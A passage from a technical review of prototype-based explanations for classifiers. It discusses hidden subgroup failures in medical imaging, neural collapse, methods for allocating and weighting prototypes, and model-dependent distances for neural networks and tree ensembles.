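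They examined classifiers for three kinds of X-ray, using subgroup labels from a radiologist. For two of the tasks they report AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one. For hip fractures they report sensitivity, the share of true cases that the classifier detects.

| Task and measure | All cases | Subgroup | Share of the class | Result in the subgroup |
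|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung (AUC) | 0.87 | with a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 |
| | | without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 |
| Hip fracture (sensitivity) | 0.981 | cervical fractures | 13% | 0.911 |
| | | subtle fractures | 6% | 0.900 |
| Abnormal bone or joint (AUC) | 0.91 | surgical hardware | 11% | 0.98 |
| | | degenerative joint disease | 43% | 0.76 |

The result for collapsed lungs is the most serious. A chest drain is the usual treatment, so doctors have already diagnosed the patients whose images show one. The classifier did well on these patients and much worse on untreated ones, whose condition can be fatal. A radiologist discovered this by reviewing the classifier's errors and noticing that many of the missed cases had no drain.

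Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested whether clustering could find the subgroups without a radiologist. They used k-means to divide each class into two to five clusters, based on the numbers each network computes just before its output, and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. For bones and joints, the two clusters had nearly the same share of images with hardware, 29% and 26%. So clustering may find a clinically important subgroup, but it isn't guaranteed to.

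### What newer studies of subgroups add

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognize an enlarged heart using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. They then divided the test images into 15 clusters without first separating them by class. The classifier's accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these clusters, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded facts such as age, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam.

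This comparison overstates the advantage of clustering. The method clusters images partly by the classifier's predictions, and the cluster with the lowest accuracy consists almost entirely of images that the classifier labelled positive. Its accuracy of 0.61 is therefore close to the share of its patients who have an enlarged heart. Without this cluster, accuracy ranges from 0.76 to 0.92, hardly wider than the range for the recorded groups.

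The same difficulty affects a result in an earlier study of theirs. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found a cluster of 721 benign and 17 malignant skin lesions on which a classifier was right only 5% of the time, so the classifier must have called most of the benign lesions malignant. Malignant lesions are rare in that collection, so any cluster of images with the prediction "malignant" will be mostly false alarms. Such a cluster is useful for finding errors, but it need not be a visually distinct kind of lesion.

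A test with known subgroups gives better evidence that the clusters can be real. Bissoto and colleagues added two artificial marks to the X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, and the clustering isolated all four combinations of the marks. In the unaltered images, it found a cluster with many pacemakers, and the classifier did badly on that cluster. Retraining the classifier to do better on it raised balanced accuracy on images with labelled pacemakers from 70.0% to 73.2%. There were only 200 such images, so the gain could be due to chance.

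The clusters differed most in how the technician took the image, such as from the front or from the side, and less in patient characteristics. An analyst who chose one prototype per cluster might therefore see mostly different camera positions rather than different kinds of disease. Some clusters had no distinguishing trait among those recorded. Two of these had similar profiles, yet the classifier's sensitivity differed between them by 24 percentage points.

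The clusters also depended on the embedding. Bissoto and colleagues first used CLIP, a network trained on ordinary images with captions, and then repeated the experiment with a version trained on biomedical material. Accuracy varied between clusters by about as much as before, but the clusters differed. Four of the 15 clusters from the biomedical version were linked to lung disease, compared with none of the 15 from the general one. The researchers had fixed the number of clusters at 15 in advance. Referring to "the" clusters of a class is therefore risky without naming the embedding and the settings.

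Li, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Metadata* that clusters of this kind may reveal variation without showing doctors what failed or why. Their method starts from traits that already have names, such as age group or image quality, and predicts each trait from the image when nobody has recorded it. It corrects these predictions using a small set of images with recorded traits. They used the resulting groups with five existing training methods on three collections of medical images. Accuracy on the worst group rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons, although average accuracy fell in four. With named groups, each prototype could have a caption that a doctor understands, but the method can't find a subgroup that nobody thought to name.

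### Neural collapse

When the distance comes from the classifier itself, clusters in the inputs can disappear. Poché and colleagues describe a common way of building a network into the distance, which is to compare the outputs of its last hidden layer:

$$d(x, x') = \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert.$$

Here h(x) is the embedding from which the network calculates its answer. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) continued training networks that already classified practically all of their training examples correctly. Across seven image collections and three types of network, the embeddings of each class moved closer and closer to their average. They called this neural collapse.

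A usual measure of it is

$$\mathrm{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{tr}\bigl(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{+}\bigr),$$

where C is the number of classes, Σ_W describes the spread within classes and Σ_B the spread between the class averages. (The symbol ⁺ marks a kind of inverse, so the formula works like a ratio.) In a complete collapse it reaches zero, and all members of a class have the same embedding.

At that point no method can distinguish a typical member from an unusual one. In the twelve-point dataset, a collapsed network might turn every class A input into −1 and every class B input into +1. The examples at 2 and 14 would have the same embedding, so either could be the prototype of class A. With one prototype per class, a nearest-prototype classifier using these embeddings would label all twelve examples correctly. Papyan and colleagues found that the network's own decisions approach this rule,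 choosing the class with the nearest average embedding. A single prototype per class could therefore reproduce the classifier perfectly and still leave a person unaware that class A has two clusters.

The problem also affects networks that have not fully collapsed. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to a paradox in searching a network's embeddings for subgroups. Training encourages the network to ignore variation that is irrelevant to the label, but that variation may be what distinguishes a subgroup from the rest of its class.

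### How much structure survives

Real networks seldom collapse completely. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether subgroups remain visible in the little variation that is left. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs. They trained a network on the merged labels until it collapsed by the usual measures, then reduced the embeddings of each merged class to two dimensions and split them into two clusters with k-means.

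The clusters matched the original classes so well that a simple classifier trained on them reached over 93% accuracy on new images with the original ten labels. The same type of network achieves about the same accuracy when it has all ten labels from the start. The separation was still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

However, Yang and colleagues knew that each merged class contained two original classes, and they chose the matching between clusters and class names that gave the highest accuracy. An analyst looking for unknown subgroups has neither advantage. Airplanes and dogs are also much easier to tell apart than most subgroups of a natural class. When the researchers used a collection whose broad classes group similar things, the clusters mixed bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, though they separated buses and trains from bicycles. The effect appeared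 in two types of network, ResNet and DenseNet, but not in a third, VGG.

Whether a prototype method can use this remaining structure depends on how it sets its scale. Suppose the averages of two classes are 1 apart, and one class has two clusters that are 0.01 apart and 0.001 wide. Covering with a radius of 0.1 chooses one prototype, because a single ball covers the whole class. MMD-critic with a kernel of that width in effect does the same, because all members of the class have a similarity of nearly 1. K-medoids has an advantage here because it ignores the other classes. Run within the class, it can still find both clusters, since multiplying all the distances in a class by the same number doesn't change which medoids are best.

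An analyst could also use a version of the network saved earlier in training. Yang and colleagues found that the embeddings clustered first by the natural groups in the images and only later by the labels. Another possible check is to embed examples that the network did not train on. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the collapse seen in training examples does not appear in test examples, although other researchers have found that it does. If the collapse is limited to training examples, prototypes come from the examples whose differences the network has suppressed most.

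Papers still give conflicting accounts of neural collapse. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) calls it well documented but discusses practical obstacles to reaching it, while *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* states that inspection of the relevant layers does not support it. The experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that both can be partly right, because a class can become much smaller relative to the distances between classes and still keep its internal arrangement.

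### Continuous variation

Many classes vary without forming clusters. The slant of a handwritten 7, for example, varies continuously over a wide range. If an analyst asks k-medoids for two prototypes of the 7s, it will return two, and a person may conclude that there are two kinds of 7. Similarly, the 493 prototypes that Bien and Tibshirani's method chose for the digit 0 don't mean that there are 493 kinds of 0, because a fixed radius places prototypes at intervals along a continuous range.

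The total distance roughly indicates which case applies. When members are spread evenly along one feature, a second medoid halves the total, because each prototype then covers half the range. This happens in class B, where the total falls from 6 to 3. In class A it falls from 30 to 7, less than a quarter of its original value, which suggests a real gap. With more features, the drop for an even spread is smaller, so the comparison needs a different baseline. For a continuous range, it would be better to show the prototypes in order, from upright to slanted, than as separate types.

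### Rare clusters and noise

The far pair in class A, 14 and 15, could be a small subgroup or two mistakes. Wilson's editing method treats them as mistakes because it deletes examples that their neighbours would misclassify. If it uses three neighbours, the nearest to 14 are 15, 10 and 9, and both 10 and 9 belong to class B. Two of the three nearest to 15 also belong to class B, so the method deletes the whole cluster.

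Methods that force prototypes apart make the opposite error. Suppose a mistyped measurement adds a class A example at 100. The best two medoids are then 3 and 100, with a total distance of 30, compared with 92 for 2 and 15. The outlier becomes the second prototype, and the overview again omits the far pair. Covering with a radius of 2.5 would also choose the outlier, but only after representing both clusters.

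The usual protection is a minimum cluster size. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered only clusters with more than 100 images, and Li and colleagues left out very small groups when they measured the worst performance. But in the hip fracture data, the two subgroups with significantly lower sensitivity had 81 and 38 cases, so a limit of 100 would have excluded a cluster made up of either. This is a serious problem in medicine, where dangerous conditions are often rarer than mild ones.

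More data can help show whether a cluster is a real subgroup or a group of unrelated errors. If the sample doubles, a real subgroup should grow to about twice its size in the same place, whereas new unrelated errors will usually turn up elsewhere. When more data aren't available, someone who knows the subject has to look at the examples.

### Mislabelled groups

Label errors can also form a cluster if they have a common cause. In the bone and joint X-rays, the original labels marked only 60% of the images with degenerative joint disease as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest this is because radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports. The "normal" class therefore contains many images of worn joints, and a method that represents every cluster might present one of them as a typical normal joint.

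A radiologist who saw that prototype would probably notice the error and learn something important about the data, but a student might learn a false idea of a normal joint. Covering penalizes a prototype for being close to another class, so it makes such a prototype less likely if the mislabelled images lie among correctly labelled abnormal ones. But the penalty applies equally to a real subgroup that resembles another class. For checking labels, k-medoids within each class seems better because it can reveal the suspicious group.

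### Is one prototype enough for the most common case?

Someone who only wants to know what a class usually looks like may not need a second prototype. Five of the seven members of class A are within a distance of 2 of the example at 2, which represents those five well. A single prototype is enough for this purpose if one cluster is clearly the largest and the method picks a member from its centre. The member closest to the mean, at 4, would be a poor choice even for this purpose. If the two clusters were equally large, neither would be the most common case.

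Collapsed lungs are a good test because 80% of the cases in the test set had a chest drain, so a single typical X-ray would probably show a drain. It would accurately represent the usual case, and might even alert a doctor that most of these patients had already been treated. But it wouldn't represent the 20% without a drain, who need a diagnosis more urgently and on whom the classifier performs much worse.

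The defence fails when the prototype is supposed to explain the classifier, because a global explanation also has to cover uncommon inputs. A classifier also doesn't necessarily do well on large clusters and badly on small ones. Among the abnormal bones and joints, the classifier did best on surgical hardware, which appeared in 11% of the cases, and worst on degenerative disease, which appeared in 43%.

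If there is room for only one prototype, it should at least be shown with its coverage, the share of the class within a set distance of it. At a radius of 2.5, the example at 2 covers 71% of the class, so a person who sees that figure knows that the other two of the seven members may look quite different.

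## How many prototypes should each class get, and should they count equally?

In the twelve-point dataset, class A needs two prototypes and class B needs only one. One prototype per class would leave out one of class A's clusters, and two per class would give class B one it doesn't need. With twelve examples, a person can see this and adjust the list by hand, but an analyst with hundreds of classes needs a rule for deciding how many prototypes each class gets.

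### Ways to set the number

The simplest rule is to give every class the same number of prototypes, which makes the list easy to lay out and lets the analyst know its length in advance. But examples usually vary more in some classes than in others. Among the postal digits, the covering method picked 7 prototypes for the 1s and 493 for the 0s, so any equal number would give too many 1s or too few 0s.

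A stopping rule based on distance lets the number of prototypes differ between classes. Tan and colleagues' 2016 method starts with one prototype for a class and checks whether every member is close enough to it. If not, it splits the class into two groups with k-medoids, finds a prototype for each group and checks again. Suppose the limit is a distance of 2.5 and each group's prototype is its medoid. Class B then needs only the example at 8. Class A starts with the example at 3, which is too far from those at 14 and 15, so the method splits the class and stops with two prototypes, one at 2 and the other at either 14 or 15.

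This rule ensures that no member is far from a prototype, but a single outlier can force another split, and the analyst can't predict how many prototypes there will be. The extra prototypes also didn't reliably improve classification. On the iris data, going from three prototypes to six raised accuracy from 87% to 93%, which is two more flowers classified correctly out of 30. On the diabetes data, going from two to eight lowered accuracy from 72% to 70%, and a stricter limit lowered it to 69%.

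An analyst can also set a penalty for each prototype, as Bien and Tibshirani do with λ. In k-medoids the penalty is in units of distance, and another prototype is worth adding if it lowers the total distance by more than λ. The penalty has no natural value, and someone who switches from metres to centimetres has to multiply it by 100 to get the same prototypes.

With a shared budget, the analyst fixes the total number of prototypes across all classes, and an algorithm assigns each one to the class where it helps most. This seems the most practical rule when people will read the list, because they can read only so many prototypes in total.

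### The adaptive greedy algorithm

Tan, Soloviev, Hooker and Wells (2020) developed the shared budget in a later paper, also called *Tree Space Prototypes*, which uses a different method from the 2016 one. They add up the k-medoids objective over all classes:

$$f(\mathcal{P}) = \sum_{c}\ \sum_{x_i \in \mathcal{X}_c}\ \min_{z \in \mathcal{P}_c} d(x_i, z), \qquad \sum_c |\mathcal{P}_c| = m.$$

Here 𝒳_c is the set of members of class c, 𝒫_c is the set of its prototypes, and m is the total number of prototypes allowed. Only this total is fixed, so giving one class more prototypes leaves fewer for the others.

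A greedy algorithm can't start from an empty list, because the distance to the nearest prototype has no value when a class has none. The 2020 paper solves this with placeholder examples:

1. Give each class a placeholder, an imaginary prototype at the same distance D from every member. D must be at least as large as any distance between two members of a class.
2. For every example not yet on the list, calculate how much f would fall if the example became a prototype of its own class.
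3. Add the example with the largest reduction, whichever class it belongs to.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list has m prototypes, then discard the placeholders.

For the twelve-point dataset with D = 15, the total distance starts at 12 × 15 = 180 and falls as follows:

| Step | Prototype added | Reduction | Total distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (class A) | 75 | 105 |
| 2 | 8 (class B) | 69 | 36 |
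| 3 | 14 or 15 (class A) | 22 | 14 |
| 4 | 0 or 1 (class A) | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 6, 7, 9 or 10 (class B) | 2 | 8 |

The sharp drop after the third step suggests stopping there. Any penalty per prototype between 4 and 22 would stop the algorithm at the same point, so in a greedy method a penalty and a limit on the number of prototypes are two ways of cutting off the same sequence. The list isn't quite the best of its length, since replacing 3 with 2 would lower the total to 13, but the algorithm never changes an earlier choice.

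With three prototypes, the adaptive list represents every cluster and labels all twelve examples correctly. A uniform list can't have three prototypes here, only two, which leave a total distance of 36, or four, which leave at least 10. The adaptive list also reaches 10 with four prototypes, so it has no advantage at that length.

### Small classes and the placeholder distance

The value of D determines whether small classes get prototypes. Suppose a third class had a single member. Its first prototype would save 15, less than the 22 saved by class A's second, so with a budget of three the small class would get no prototype. Raising D above 22 would give it one. With a large enough D, every class gets one prototype before any class gets two, provided the budget is at least as large as the number of classes.

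The reduction in f, measured from the placeholders, meets the conditions for the 63% guarantee, but the guarantee becomes weaker as D grows. With three prototypes and D = 15, the largest possible reduction is 167, and the algorithm achieves 166. The guarantee only ensures a reduction of about 106, which would leave a total distance of 74, compared with 13 for the best list. It is this weak because most of the reduction comes from replacing the placeholders, which almost any list would do.

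After the first round, large classes still have an advantage because f adds up distances over all their members. Suppose one class has 1,000 members and another has 10. A prototype that brings the large class's members closer by 0.1 on average reduces the total distance by 100, while one that brings the small class's members closer by 5 on average reduces it by 50. The 2020 paper therefore includes a variant that divides each class's sum by its number of members. The reductions become 0.1 and 5, so the small class gets the prototype.

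In the twelve-point dataset, this weighting changes only the order of the first two steps. The weighted variant seems better for an overview, because a reader needs more examples of a class that varies a lot, whether or not it is common. An analyst who cares about the average training example would prefer the unweighted variant.

Neither variant accounts for how close a class is to the others. In the table above, the fourth prototype goes to class A although three already classify everything correctly. A varied class can therefore use up much of the budget even if nobody could confuse it with another class.

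Tan, Soloviev, Hooker and Wells found that nearest-prototype classifiers could do as well as the original tree ensembles, or better. This supports using the prototypes and the distance together, but it doesn't show how much adaptive allocation contributed, because the distance comes from the trained trees and already contains much of what they learned.

### Optimal transport and implicit weights

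Each medoid represents the members nearest to it, and these groups can differ greatly in size. In class A, the prototype at 2 represents five examples and the one at 14 represents two. K-medoids doesn't explicitly assign weights, but in effect it gives these prototypes weights of 5/7 and 2/7.

Optimal transport makes the weights explicit. Imagine each of the n examples as a pile of sand with weight 1/n, and each prototype as a container. Moving sand costs its weight times the distance, and optimal transport finds the cheapest way to move all the sand into the containers:

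$$\min_{\gamma \ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\, d(z_i, x_j), \qquad \sum_i \gamma_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \sum_j \gamma_{ij} = w_i.$$

The amount γᵢⱼ is the weight moved from example xⱼ to prototype zᵢ, and wᵢ is the total weight zᵢ receives. If the wᵢ can take any values, each example sends all its weight to its nearest prototype, and the transport objective equals the k-medoids objective divided by n. For this reason, *SPOT* describes k-medoids as a special case of its method.

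In *Uniform Prototype Selection via Partial Optimal Transport with Submodular Guarantees*, Chanda, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) object to weighting prototypes unequally. When they ran k-medoids on CIFAR-10 photographs, the weights were consistently skewed. They argue that rare classes tend to get low-weight prototypes, and that these may be poor examples because they contribute little to the objective. Their method, UniPROT, gives every prototype the same weight, wᵢ = 1/k for k prototypes.

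In class A, each of two prototypes must then take 3.5 examples' worth of sand:

| | k-medoids | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Best prototypes | 2, and 14 or 15 | 1 and 14 |
| Examples per prototype | 5 and 2 | 3.5 and 3.5 |
| Total distance | 7 | 19.5 |

The prototype at 14 represents the far pair, the example at 4, and half of the example at 3. The other prototype no longer represents the upper end of its cluster, so it moves from 2 to 1, away from the cluster's centre.

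### How UniPROT makes greedy selection work

Equal weights are awkward for a greedy algorithm because every prototype's share changes as the list grows. A single prototype gets all the weight, two get half each, and three get a third each, so the value of a prototype depends on how many will follow. Chanda and colleagues multiply the objective by the length of the list and show that the result is superadditive, meaning that two separate lists combined are worth at least the sum of their individual values. This is nearly the opposite of diminishing returns, which the usual proof for greedy selection requires, so that proof doesn't apply.

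UniPROT avoids the problem by fixing each share at 1/k from the first step, where k is the final length of the list. The first prototype takes only the nearest 1/k of the sand, and the rest stays where it is. This is called partial optimal transport. Later prototypes draw on what is left, so the objective has diminishing returns. Once the list has k prototypes, their containers hold all the sand, so the partial problem is the same as the original one.

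Greedy selection therefore reaches at least 63% of the best value for the original problem too. This value is a similarity, equal to a constant minus the distance, so the guarantee is again weaker in terms of distance. In class A with k = 2, the examples at 1, 2 and 3 tie in the first step, and whichever one the algorithm chooses, it adds 14 next.

Each exact step solves a transport problem for every candidate. The faster version leaves the earlier prototypes' sand in place and gives each candidate the nearest sand still available. Its guarantee is lower, at 1 − e^(−α), where α is at most 1 and depends on how much each candidate's similarities vary. On MNIST digits, its estimates of each improvement were close to the exact values, and it runs about as fast as greedy k-medoids.

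### Do equal weights protect rare cases?

Equal weights can also leave a small cluster without a prototype. If we remove the example at 15, class A has five examples in the larger cluster and one at 14. K-medoids still chooses 2 and 14. With equal weights, a prototype at 14 would also have to represent two examples from the distant larger cluster, so the best pair becomes 1 and 4.

A simple calculation shows when this happens. Suppose a class consists of two tight clusters a distance L apart, and the smaller one contains a share s of the members. Without a prototype there, its sand has to travel, at a cost of sL. With one prototype there, and 1/k larger than s, the container has to be filled from the other cluster, at a cost of (1/k − s)L. The prototype is worth placing only if

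$$s > \frac{1}{2k}.$$

With two prototypes, the smaller cluster must contain more than a quarter of the class to get one. The far pair makes up 2/7 of the class, which is just enough. A cluster with 3% of the members would get a prototype only if the class had at least 17. K-medoids has no such threshold and will represent even a tiny cluster, or an outlier, if it is far enough from the other members.

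Chanda and colleagues tested larger lists on imbalanced image data. In one MNIST experiment, the digits 0 and 5 each made up 5% of the images to be represented, and the other eight digits made up the rest. In another, 0 and 7 each made up 3%. They also used a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes are much rarer than others. The methods chose prototypes without labels from a separate collection with equal numbers of each class. A nearest-prototype classifier then used these prototypes to label the imbalanced images.

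On both image collections, UniPROT's prototypes gave higher accuracy on the rare classes than k-medoids prototypes did. Chanda and colleagues report these accuracies only in graphs. They also say that accuracy on the common classes did not fall, but the graphs show only the rare ones.

These tests provide little evidence about whether a reader should see weights. The classifier did not use the k-medoids weights, because they made its results worse, so the experiment compares only which examples the two methods chose. The setting also differs from an ordinary overview, where an analyst who knows the labels can choose prototypes for each class separately and guarantee every class at least one, as the adaptive greedy algorithm does with a large enough D. Equal weights would then affect only the clusters within a class.

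The paper's numerical tables cover a different use, selecting training examples for language models. Chanda and colleagues trained Microsoft's Phi-3 on mathematics problems from 14 sources, the largest nearly 300 times the size of the smallest. The model averaged 62.7% on six tests with UniPROT's selections from each source, compared with 60.6% for CoLM, a method based on k-medoids. Equal weights may well be useful in training, where each selected example has the same influence on the model, but that reason doesn't carry over to a person reading a list of prototypes.

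### What unequal weights tell a reader

Chanda and colleagues also argue that weighted prototypes are hard for people to interpret and that uneven emphasis can bias perception. They cite a psychology textbook for the second claim and tested neither claim with people. *SPOT*, which has three of the same authors, treats the weights as useful information about how important each prototype is in representing the data.

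The percentages matter to someone who wants to know what a class is like. Without "71%" and "29%", prototypes 2 and 14 would suggest that class A has two equally common kinds of member.

But a prototype with a small share can still be important, as the example of collapsed lungs without a chest drain showed. It seems best to show all prototypes at the same size and print each one's share beside it, much as Bien and Tibshirani print how many images each digit covers. The reader then learns how common each kind is without the layout suggesting that rare kinds matter less.

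The shares can mislead if one cluster has several prototypes. Suppose the prototypes of class A are 1, 3 and 14. The first two split a cluster of five examples, so each stands for about 2.5, and the third stands for a cluster of two. The three shares are nearly equal, although one cluster is two and a half times the size of the other. An analyst should add up the shares within each cluster before showing them.

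ProtoDash weights need more care because they aren't shares of the data. The weights for 2 and 14 were 0.429 and 0.238, or 64% and 36% when rescaled to sum to 100%, while the actual shares are 71% and 29%.

### How many examples can people use?

Researchers often select more prototypes than they show. For a user study, *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) used ProtoDash to generate more than ten prototypes per class from a collection of loans, but showed participants the same prototype for every case. How many prototypes to show is therefore a separate decision from how many the algorithm needs to represent the data.

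*A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (Yeo, van der Heever and colleagues, 2023) reports that experts interviewed about credit decisions considered two prototypes too few, and it describes the prototypes as representing the whole dataset. The finding comes from *An Explanation Framework for Interpretable Credit Scoring* (Demajo, Vella and Dingli, 2021), where the prototypes were used to explain a single loan application. ProtoDash selected six similar past applications, and the experts saw the two with the largest weights next to the new one. By the definitions used here, these are nearest similar examples, not prototypes of a class.

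Demajo and colleagues interviewed seven loan or risk officers at banks and financial institutions in Malta, for about an hour each. Only two of the seven thought two examples were enough, and most said three or four would be more useful. Yet six of the seven called the same explanation sufficiently detailed. The officers didn't know the dataset well, which Demajo and colleagues say made the explanations harder to understand.

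More examples might not have satisfied everyone. The similar applications scored 3.3 out of 5 for how well they clarified the prediction, compared with 4.5 for a decision tree of the whole model and 4.1 for a short rule about the application. They were also the least preferred of the three. Two officers objected to comparing applications at all, saying that every case is different and that an applicant who looks reliable can still default if their circumstances change unexpectedly.

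The preference for three or four examples is therefore the opinion of a few people about explanations of individual decisions. Demajo and colleagues didn't test whether a third or fourth example improved anyone's judgement. Their task could hardly have shown an improvement, since all seven officers already agreed with the model after seeing two examples.

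## Do prototypes describe the classifier or only its training data?

Two classifiers that behave differently can have the same prototypes. Suppose one classifier for the twelve-point dataset labels every input below 5 as class A and every other input as class B. It misclassifies two of the twelve examples, 14 and 15. A second classifier does the same, except that it labels every input above 12 as class A, so it classifies all twelve correctly. With a radius of 2.5, the covering method chooses 2 and 14 for class A and 8 for class B for both classifiers, because it uses only the examples and their true labels.

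When run on the three prototypes, both classifiers label 2 as A and 8 as B, but the first labels 14 as B and the second labels it as A. Without these outputs, a person who saw 14 listed under class A would wrongly conclude that the first classifier labels high values as A.

### The explanation must change when the model does

An explanation of a classifier f can depend on f and on the training data D, so we can write it as E(f, D). If the prototypes come only from the data, then

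$$E(f_1, D) = E(f_2, D)$$

for any two classifiers, and the list can't help anyone find out which of the two they have. An explanation of a model should therefore change when the model changes, at least if the change affects how the model works.

Data-only prototypes carry some indirect information about the classifier. Someone who knows that a classifier is right about 99% of the data can expect it to label most typical examples correctly. But the accuracy doesn't show where the errors are, and the classifier could be wrong about every member of a cluster that contains 1% of the examples.

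A common way to test an explanation is to replace the trained network with one that has random weights. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, applied this test to 14 measures of how relevant a training example is to a new input. For each measure, they ranked the training examples once with a trained network and once with a random one, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that training the network did not change the ranking. A measure needed a correlation near zero to pass.

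Measures that compare raw inputs fail by definition because they don't use the network. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity (which compares the directions of two lists of numbers) passed when they compared the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, but failed when they compared the outputs of all layers together. A likely reason is that the early layers preserve much of the similarity between inputs even when their weights are random.

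Hanawa and colleagues studied nearest examples, but prototype methods use many of the same distances. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, notes that the test works for any type of explanation if the similarity between two explanations can be measured. For prototypes, one could count how many stay on the list.

Passing the test proves little, because a program that picked prototypes at random, using the network's weights as its random seed, would also pass. A method can also fail the test without being faulty. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) points out that a partly randomized model may still make meaningful predictions, in which case its explanations may rightly stay the same.

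### Using the classifier's outputs

The easiest way to include the classifier in the explanation is to print its output beside each prototype. Poché and colleagues recommend doing this for criticisms as well. However, the classifier may give different outputs for examples near a prototype. A third classifier that labels only inputs below 3 as class A gives the same outputs as the first one on 2, 14 and 8, but it also gets 3 and 4 wrong. An analyst can catch this by counting how many of the examples nearest to each prototype receive the same output as the prototype. At 2, the count is five out of five for the first classifier and three out of five for the third.

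Another way is to choose the prototypes using predicted labels instead of true ones. The first classifier's predicted class B consists of 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 14 and 15. Covering with a radius of 2.5 again picks 2, 8 and 14, but 14 is now a prototype of class B. The prototypes now show what the classifier labels as B, so they differ between the two classifiers. The analyst still has to allow enough prototypes, because if each predicted class got only its densest example, the list would be 2 and 8 for both classifiers.

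Using predicted labels instead of true labels makes no difference if the classifier is right about every training example, as large neural networks often are. The analyst then needs examples the classifier did not train on.

Some methods use both the data and the model's outputs. Poché and colleagues describe M-PEER, which is for models that predict a number instead of a class. It searches for prototypes that give low error, stay faithful to the model and are easy to interpret. According to *Expanding Data-Agnostic Pivotal Instances Selection Models with Proximity Trees and Ensemble Learning* (Cascione, Setzu and colleagues, 2026), these prototypes are synthetic rather than real cases.

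### Distances from a trained network

The model can also affect which examples count as close. One approach weights each feature by how much the trained network relies on it. Another, called COLE, scores how much each feature contributed to the network's output for each example, then measures the distance between the examples' scores. Two 7s are close if the network relied on the same strokes in both. Poché and colleagues caution that other researchers doubt whether such scores capture what happens inside a network.

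The most common choice is the distance between embeddings. Hanawa and colleagues put embeddings and other measures through two further tests. The first checks whether the most similar training example belongs to the class that the network predicted. For the second, they randomly merged the classes of a dataset into two large ones, trained a network on the merged labels, and checked whether the most similar example came from the same original class. The average scores were:

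| Measure | Depends on the model | Same class | Same original class after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw inputs | no | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | yes | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Cosine similarity, last hidden layer | yes | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Cosine similarity, all hidden layers | no | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | yes | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Using the last hidden layer instead of raw inputs greatly improved agreement on the class but not on the original classes hidden within it. One would expect this from neural collapse, which can hide a class's separate clusters.

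The gradient of an example lists how a slight change to each weight in the network would change the training error on that example. Two examples have similar gradients if training on either would push the weights in the same direction. Gradient similarity had the best score on both tests and also depends on the model, so it seems promising for choosing prototypes. But the scores in the last column varied widely between experiments, with standard deviations of about 0.2. A gradient also contains one number for every weight, so comparing thousands of examples takes a lot of computation for a large network.

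### Distances from a tree ensemble

For a random forest, the natural measure is proximity, the share of trees in which two examples reach the same terminal node. A tree that splits the twelve-point dataset at 5 and at 12 puts 2 and 14 in different nodes, although both belong to class A, because any interval that contains both would also contain class B points. Tree proximity therefore keeps their clusters apart, while a collapsed network would merge them.

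All examples in the same node are equally close. In this tree, the five examples from 0 to 4 have a proximity of 1 to one another, so proximity gives no reason to choose 2 over 0 as the prototype. Choosing either is faithful to the tree, which treats all five alike, but a person who saw only 0 would get a poor idea of the cluster.

The original proximity exaggerates how well a forest distinguishes the classes, because it counts trees that trained on the examples being compared. A fully grown tree separates the classes in its own training sample almost perfectly. Each tree's sample is drawn at random with replacement and leaves out about 37% of the examples. Out-of-bag proximity avoids the bias by counting, for each pair of examples, only the trees that trained on neither.

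A newer version, geometry- and accuracy-preserving (GAP) proximity, follows the forest's predictions more closely. For an example i, it uses the set Sᵢ of trees that did not train on i:

$$\mathrm{prox}(i,j) = \frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{t \in S_i} \frac{c_j(t)\,[\,j \text{ is in } i\text{'s node}\,]}{|M_i(t)|}.$$

Here cⱼ(t) is the number of times that tree t's sample includes j, and |Mᵢ(t)| is the number of sampled examples in i's terminal node, counting repeats. If the node contains one example twice and another once, the first counts for 2/3 and the second for 1/3. Adding up these proximities for each class gives the forest's prediction for i, so each proximity measures how much that training example contributes to the vote.

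Boosted trees need a different adjustment. In boosting, each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones, so some trees change the predictions much more than others. Tan, Soloviev, Hooker and Wells introduced a distance for such models in their 2020 paper. The general form of a weighted proximity is

$$\mathrm{prox}_w(i,j) = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,[\,i \text{ and } j \text{ share a node in tree } t\,]}{\sum_t w_t},$$

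where wₜ measures how much tree t contributes, for instance by the variance of its outputs. Suppose one tree splits the twelve-point dataset at 5 and a second splits it at 12. The examples at 8 and 14 share a node only in the first tree, so their proximity is 0.5 if the trees count equally. If the first tree has three times the weight of the second, it is 0.75.

In *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest*, Yampolsky, Desai and colleagues (2024) compared the forest measures with Euclidean distance on five datasets. They chose prototypes with k-medoids and gave each test example the class of its nearest prototype. They reported F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of predictions for a class that are correct with the share of the class's examples that the classifier finds.

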